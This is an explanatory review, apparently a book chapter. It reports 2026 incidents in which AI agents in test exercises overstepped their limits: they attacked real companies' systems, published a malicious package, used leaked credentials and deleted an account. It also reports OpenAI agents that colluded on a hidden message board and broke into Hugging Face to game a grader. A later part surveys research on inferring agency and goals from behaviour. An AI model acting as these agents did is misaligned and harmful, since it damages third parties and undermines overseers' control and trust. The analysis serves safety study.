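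### Real systems treated as part of an exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, which involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left a connection open. No prompt specified which systems were fair targets. The incidents differed in what else went wrong and in how the models interpreted the real systems they reached.

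| Model | Further circumstances | How the model described the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise pointed towards a public software repository | Simulated | Time ran out |
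| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, and finally real | The model stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

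Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed. The false description also made mistakes easier. Designers of these exercises include realistic details on purpose, so a realistic website doesn't prove that a model has left the exercise. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

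### What changed when Anthropic replayed the runs

To separate the model's contribution from the environment's, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited what the model had just read and let it continue. This method allows controlled comparisons on part of a real incident, like those researchers make with invented scenarios.

The researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from its run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated about 1 per cent that way in its written reasoning, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. The gap somewhat exaggerates the model's bias, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had put to the model during the run, and the copies hadn't read the earlier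 context, which included the false statement about internet access.

Editing the evidence to include stronger signs of a real internet, at the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The false description can't explain why the model carried on after acknowledging that the description might be wrong.

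During a long run, the model's own recent actions also influenced its later choices. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so adding a registration record for the company made almost no difference. It acted against the target in 67 per cent of replays with the record and 69 per cent without it. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model had wrongly assumed that it had permission because it could reach the company and recognised the name.

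The internal research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong answer. When the researchers gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns in every replay that began at the point where it had found its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times. The lack of a way to quit was therefore an important part of the environment, at least for these two models.

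In July, Anthropic noted that only its newest model stopped after recognising a real target, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The replays justified this warning, because the internal model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays that began where it had originally stopped.

Anthropic didn't find a single cause in training for the biased reasoning. One possibility is that many training environments really are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. The training records give this explanation limited support. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds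 that nothing was real. But these episodes became rarer as training went on, which suggests that reward wasn't steadily reinforcing the excuse.

Better evidence suggests that other training environments could have reduced the problem. Anthropic had built tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned reward only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later trained a second branch from the same midpoint with a wider set of alignment environments. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, that branch averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

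### The same faults at Google and Meta

Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026. The conditions closely resembled those of the Opus 4.7 incident. A fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model had unintended internet access. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in July, before it ran the replays.

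Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. Shepparton News quotes Meta as saying that a mistake by Irregular, an independent testing company, had given the model internet access. Irregular had also supplied the tests in the Google and Anthropic incidents. Because the three incidents share a source, they are weak evidence about how often test environments fail, but they show that models from different developers can attack real systems when an exercise has these faults. Google's and Meta's statements don't give enough detail to tell how their models weighed the evidence.

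An agent can take unauthorised actions on the live internet even when it has been connected deliberately. Anthropic also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 did this after the testers had intentionally given it access.

### Agents that broke their isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), this case differs from Meta's and Anthropic's because OpenAI's models had no open internet connection to find by accident.

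OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to the tasks. The models were taking a test with 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents also cheated more on harder tasks in Roth and colleagues' tests, and here too longer runs may be part of the reason.

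The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they discovered that they could leave messages in a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in total and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

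Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. This resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments with teammates, but it doesn't show how much the board influenced them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. Measuring the board's influence would require comparing them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but no board.

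Anthropic's models mostly wrote that their targets were simulated or included in the exercise. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others read the same board and refused to take part, so the environment didn't determine what every agent did.

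The agents' beliefs about the grader explain why they kept going. Many had already got their flags by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so days of further work couldn't have raised their scores. Højmark and colleagues had to instil beliefs about graders deliberately, whereas here a false belief arose by accident and the agents acted on it. This is strong evidence of reward-seeking in these runs because both the agents' actions and their written reasoning point to it.

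OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

Two of OpenAI's later findings help show how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the situation. Complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model involved, so the model probably acquired these tendencies in environments it encountered before the test. But OpenAI also found that running a model with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could lower its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which means that most of that tendency depended on the situation.

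### How often such incidents happen

Case reports show that something can happen and describe the conditions in which it did. Calculating a rate also requires a count of the occasions on which it could have happened, and the result depends heavily on which occasions are counted. Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its widest search found seven among about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security, or about one in 69 million. Neither search provides the figure that matters for prevention, which is how often the model attacked a real system in runs with an open connection, a false description and a failed task.

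Anthropic tried to recreate those conditions in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. The simulation suggests that the newer models are less reckless, but it can't show what they would do to someone else's real system.

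Collections of cases are also incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed one incident, and the two affected organisations it initially reached hadn't noticed anything. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Systematic logs would help estimate how often incidents happen, but finding their causes would still require a comparison. Replays offer only a partial one, because each starts from a transcript in which the model has already gone some way towards the harmful act.

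### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, observers had trouble establishing even who had acted. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post and comment, while people watch. Within days, posts in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion or declared hostility to humans spread widely, and some commentators took them as signs of an emerging machine society.

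Observers of Moltbook had little basis for that conclusion. Each agent had a human owner, who could write its personality beforehand or tell it what to post. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the platform had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI.

Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals. A person who prompts an agent interrupts this rhythm. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. One with three gaps of half an hour and one of 14.5 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.5.

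Li traced six of the phenomena that had attracted the most attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human prompting, one had a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify. This undermines the claim that the agents produced the famous posts unaided. It doesn't show how much of any post a person wrote, because irregular timing can show that someone intervened but not what they told the agent. The method can also miss human influence. If an owner tells an agent once to behave as a prophet and then leaves it running, the agent will still post on a regular schedule.

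## How observers decide that something is an agent

People saw intentions in Moltbook posts without knowing who or what had written them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how readily people see intentions, mostly using much simpler material than a social network.

### What makes a moving shape look purposeful

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened in a short film. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student gave an almost purely geometrical description. The rest described living beings, usually people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullies the other two. Another group watched the film backwards and also mostly described living beings, but agreed less about the story. The shapes have no faces or limbs, so movement was enough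 to suggest purposes. But many things vary at once in the film, so the experiment can't show which of them matter.

Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) showed people only a single dot that changed speed and direction once. The more sharply it turned and the more it sped up, the more alive people judged it to be. In an empty field, the change has no visible outside cause, which may be why people look for a cause inside the dot.

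Obstacles give an observer more evidence about whether something is an agent. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle, and repeated this until the infants lost interest. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its old jump than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the jump now surprised them. A second group, which had first watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way, showed no such difference. Since the small circle moved identically for both groups, the position of the barrier must have determined whether the infants expected the circle to take the shortest available route.

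Adults seem to reason similarly. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) had people watch a figure move around walls and rate how likely it was to be heading for each of several marked places. A model that inferred the goal from the figure's moves, on the assumption that its route was roughly efficient, predicted the ratings well, particularly when the goal could change along the way.

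Studies of artificial agents have mostly asked people directly for their opinions. In 2019, Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues showed 106 people pictures of a humanoid robot in 34 everyday scenes. People rated each scene on a slider from a mechanical explanation (0) to a mental one (100). The average was about 41, a lean towards the mechanical. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67 per cent thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more attributed more experience to it. However, someone could attribute experience to a system without attributing intentions to it, or the reverse. Gergely and colleagues changed the surroundings, but neither of these studies did, so they don't show what in a situation makes people see an intention.

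### One corridor and many goals

An observer who correctly assumes that a robot takes efficient routes may still be unable to tell where it is going. A robot walking down a single corridor takes the same steps whether its goal is the kitchen, the charger or anything else beyond the far end. If the corridor forks, with the kitchen on the left and the charger on the right, a left turn is evidence against the charger but is still consistent with every goal on the left.

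Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved its basic theorem in 2000, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. In a known environment where reward depends only on the state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

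Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the policy's value from each state. The condition means that the agent could never gain by taking a different action for one step and then returning to its policy. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero and the condition holds for any policy, so an observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

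Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which behavior is optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an observer doesn't need to tell them apart. Experiments can remove the ambiguity in the corridor, because a robot that wants the kitchen and one that wants the charger would act differently in another building.

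### Changing the environment to find the reward

Suppose a robot can settle permanently in one of three rooms, and an observer knows that room A is its favourite (reward 1) and room C its least favourite (reward 0). To find the reward of room B, the observer builds an environment with two doors. The first always leads to B, and the second leads to A with probability $p$ and otherwise to C. An optimal robot chooses the second door if $p$ is above B's reward and the first if $p$ is below. If it chooses the second door at $p = 0.5$ and the first at $p = 0.25$, B's reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. By setting $p$ to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the observer can find B's reward to within a thousandth using ten environments. This is the reverse of the method used by Richens and colleagues' onlooker, who varied a robot's goals to recover the probabilities in its environment.

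Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs only a few environments to recover a non-constant reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. An observer who must choose from a fixed list can do nearly as well as possible by always picking the most informative environment. The proofs depend on the agent acting optimally in every environment, but a robot trained in one building is unlikely to act optimally in another.

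Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always. For such an agent, every reward function that fits a policy $\pi$ has the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. The function $v$ gives the value of each state to the agent, and the observer can choose it freely. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 100 numbers, the policy supplies 80, and 20 remain open however long the observer watches.

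The observer can't tell whether the agent chooses an action for its immediate reward or for the reward it leads to later. If a robot picks the left of two doors 75 per cent of the time, going through that door may be rewarding in itself or may lead somewhere better. Swapping the rooms behind the doors would help to separate these explanations, and so would making the robot give less weight to future reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. They assume that the observer knows $\lambda$ and that the agent's mistakes follow this particular pattern.

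### When the agent may be irrational

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that what an observer infers from behaviour depends heavily on such assumptions. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, which many different combinations of planner and reward function could produce. A robot that goes to the kitchen may have a reward for being there and plan well, have a reward for staying away and always choose the worst action, or follow a fixed rule and have no reward at all.

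New environments can't distinguish a planner that maximises $R$ from one that minimises $-R$, because the two choose the same actions in every possible environment, even though their goals are opposites. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate pairs of planner and goal like these are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour, while a true account of a person's values and biases is probably more complicated.

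People make such inferences all the time by bringing in other knowledge. Someone who sees a chess player lose a queen assumes it was a mistake, because most people who sit down to play want to win. The theorem shows that this assumption can't come from watching the moves alone. This limit matters most for systems that observers know little else about, including new kinds of artificial agents.

### Agent or device

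An observer must first decide whether to describe a system in terms of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who adopts the *physical stance* predicts from the laws of physics and the system's construction. One who adopts the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and predicts that it will act on them. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola.

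Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this choice into a calculation. They treat a device as a rule from inputs to outputs and an agent as something that pursues a goal, usually but not always by the best action. If $M_d$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and $M_g$ the same for many possible agents, then with even odds at the start,

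$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

In their grid world, the system can try to move in four directions, and there are four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device responds to what is in front of it and to its own last move, and every response is equally likely beforehand. If the system has faced situation $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and made move $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, then

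$$M_d = \prod_{c} \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

For an agent with a given goal, suppose exactly one move is best at each step. If it makes the best move in $k$ of $T$ steps, the probability of its actions, averaged over all degrees of reliability, is

$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}\,3^{\,T-k}}$$

and $M_g$ is the average of this over the four goals.

In one example, a robot already facing right takes nine steps along a corridor to a T-junction, with two balloons up one branch and two down the other. Moving right is the best move whichever balloon is the goal, so $M_g = 1/10$. Viewed as a device, the robot has met one situation nine times and always responded in the same way, so $M_d = 3!\,9!/12! = 1/220$. The robot then turns upward. This is consistent with the goal of reaching either upper balloon but counts as a mistake if the goal is a lower one. It is also the device's first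 response to a wall.

| Observation so far | Chance that it is an agent | Each upper balloon is the goal, if so | Each lower balloon is the goal, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Nine steps along the corridor | 96% | 25% | 25% |
| The turn upwards | 98% | 48% | 2% |

After nine steps, the observer is nearly certain that the robot has a goal but has learned nothing about which one. This certainty is suspicious, because a toy train on a straight track would get the same 96 per cent if the observer wrongly believed that it could have gone in four directions, and its score would keep rising with the length of the track. The formula gives agents a higher probability here because every goal predicts a move to the right from the first step, whereas a device could at first have responded in any way. An observer who thought "keep going" was a likely rule for a device would be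 less certain that the robot was an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge, and call their definition relative for that reason.

In their own tests, the results mostly match intuition. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps looked like a device by more than 200 million to one. A system that turned whenever it met a wall also looked like a device. One that went straight to a balloon looked like an agent by about 940 to one. One that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still looked like an agent, by about 98,000 to one, because such a remote place is hard to reach by accident. A system that set off for one balloon and then went to another looked like an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of goal, as Baker and colleagues' best model did.

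### Whether behaviour would change with its consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that an observer should ask what would happen if the consequences of a thing's behavior were different. An agent, by their definition, would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Someone who sees a rock blocking a pipe might conclude that it is there to stop the water, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems under the name "functional agency".

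Their procedure is easiest to follow on a grid of three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

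and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. The observer then makes two changes, one at a time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each:

- The cheese is now on the right with probability 0.1. Choosing right succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to left.
- The cheese is back in its usual place, but the mouse now slips with probability 0.75. Choosing right again succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the mouse should again switch.

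A mouse that switches both times is adapting to the consequences of its choice. But it might also want to be on a particular square, whether or not the cheese is there, so a further change makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse wants only cheese, it should now stop responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that such comparisons correctly identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them, provided, among other assumptions, that agents know about each change and always respond optimally.

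A trained policy that can no longer learn generally fails this test, but the training process that produced it passes because it would have produced a different policy in a changed environment. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into simple systems, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that guide its actions, regardless of how the system came to exist. Language models complicate the distinction between a trained policy and its training process because a model with fixed parameters can still respond to consequences described in its prompt, as Gemini did when researchers moved the shutdown to the end of its task.

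### Scoring how far a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal $U$ than by guessing at random. In a Markov decision process,

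$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a simulated agent that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal behavior. The observer uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the real system's behavior, so a system that pursues a goal badly can still count as pursuing it.

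Suppose a mouse sees the cheese on one side and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always goes away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative. The score therefore doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The paper points out that giving worse-than-random behaviour a negative sign would separate the two, but this assumes that systems are not perfectly bad at getting what they want.

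The environment affects the goal-directedness score even when the agent is always optimal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a goal region of one to four squares. Optimal policies scored 37.8 for the goal when the region was a single square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. Many different policies reach a large region, so reaching one is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When the observer didn't know the goal and searched for the best fit, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so an observer would have inferred that its goal was those squares alone, which is narrower than the goal the designers rewarded.

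The score also depends on the situations in which the observer watches the system. If touching the coin and reaching the end wall always coincide in CoinRun, both goals get the same score, whichever one the agent would pursue if the coin were moved away from the wall. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, might distinguish true goals from ones that predict behavior well only in familiar conditions. They also warn that nearly any system scores highly for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

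In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective. One of their weaker examples is that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. MEG gives every policy a score of zero there, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since nothing the mouse does in such a grid could reveal an interest in cheese.

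Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. An observer can separate some of these by putting cream cheese at one end of a corridor and bread at the other, but some more detailed description always remains untested. Other agents make the problem harder. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Working out which requires modelling how each mouse reasons about the other, and that calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

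A low score is similarly ambiguous, since a mouse that reaches the cheese only sometimes may lack interest or skill. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that measures a system's abilities in separate tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. This makes the comparison fairer, though someone still has to decide which abilities to count.

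### Agency relative to a frame

In all three tests, the observer must first choose which devices are plausible, which variables to include, or which goals to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a standard account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To judge whether a system has each property, an observer must make a commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four commitments together a reference frame. A thermostat shows what each commitment involves.

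| Property | What the observer must choose | Two choices for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Separateness | A boundary | The sensor and switch alone, or the heater as well |
| Source of action | A reference such as a set of causal variables | A model that includes only the switch and the room, or one that also includes the person who set the dial |
| Goals | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | Count any stable output as a goal, or only goals that help predict behaviour |
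| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | Switching on when the room cools, or only a change in the rule for switching on |

The third commitment is needed because any system can be given a trivial goal. A broken thermostat that always sends the same signal could have the goal of sending that signal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

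Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective instead of on the system. They propose a condition they hope anyone could measure. Class I systems react to inputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but process information by a fixed rule, and Class III systems have a rule that changes with their own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, which matches most people's intuitions.

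But the classes have the same problem. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on/off control. The difference may be that some thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at a higher one, so they must store which they did last. The line between Classes II and III is even less clear, because an observer can redescribe any changing rule as a fixed rule with a larger memory by counting the parts that change as memory. DeepMind's AdA, which learned new tasks while its network weights stayed fixed, could belong to either class, depending on whether an observer treats what it learned as stored information or as a new rule. Abel and colleagues describe this same choice about adaptation.

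The objection is still right that agency would be arbitrary if observers could choose any frame they liked. Speed also depends on a frame, but physics has exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency.

Dennett's view lies between the two positions. The observer decides whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well the stance then predicts the system is a matter of fact. The assumption that a chess program wants to win predicts its moves far better than the assumption that a stone wants to fall predicts its path. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame. On Dennett's view, agency comes in degrees and depends partly on the observer's resources, since an observer who could calculate the motion of every particle would have no practical need to attribute goals to the system.

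These accounts differ on whether the thermostat is an agent because they use different criteria. Kenton and colleagues don't count it as one, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. For Abel and colleagues, the answer depends on the chosen frame. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

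Dennett also observed that little inside a simple thermostat ties it to temperature. The same switch would regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve instead of a thermometer and a heater. If designers give the device more ways to sense and affect a room, such as detecting open windows, closing blinds and ordering fuel, its internal workings fit fewer other environments, and an observer has less freedom in saying what its goal is.
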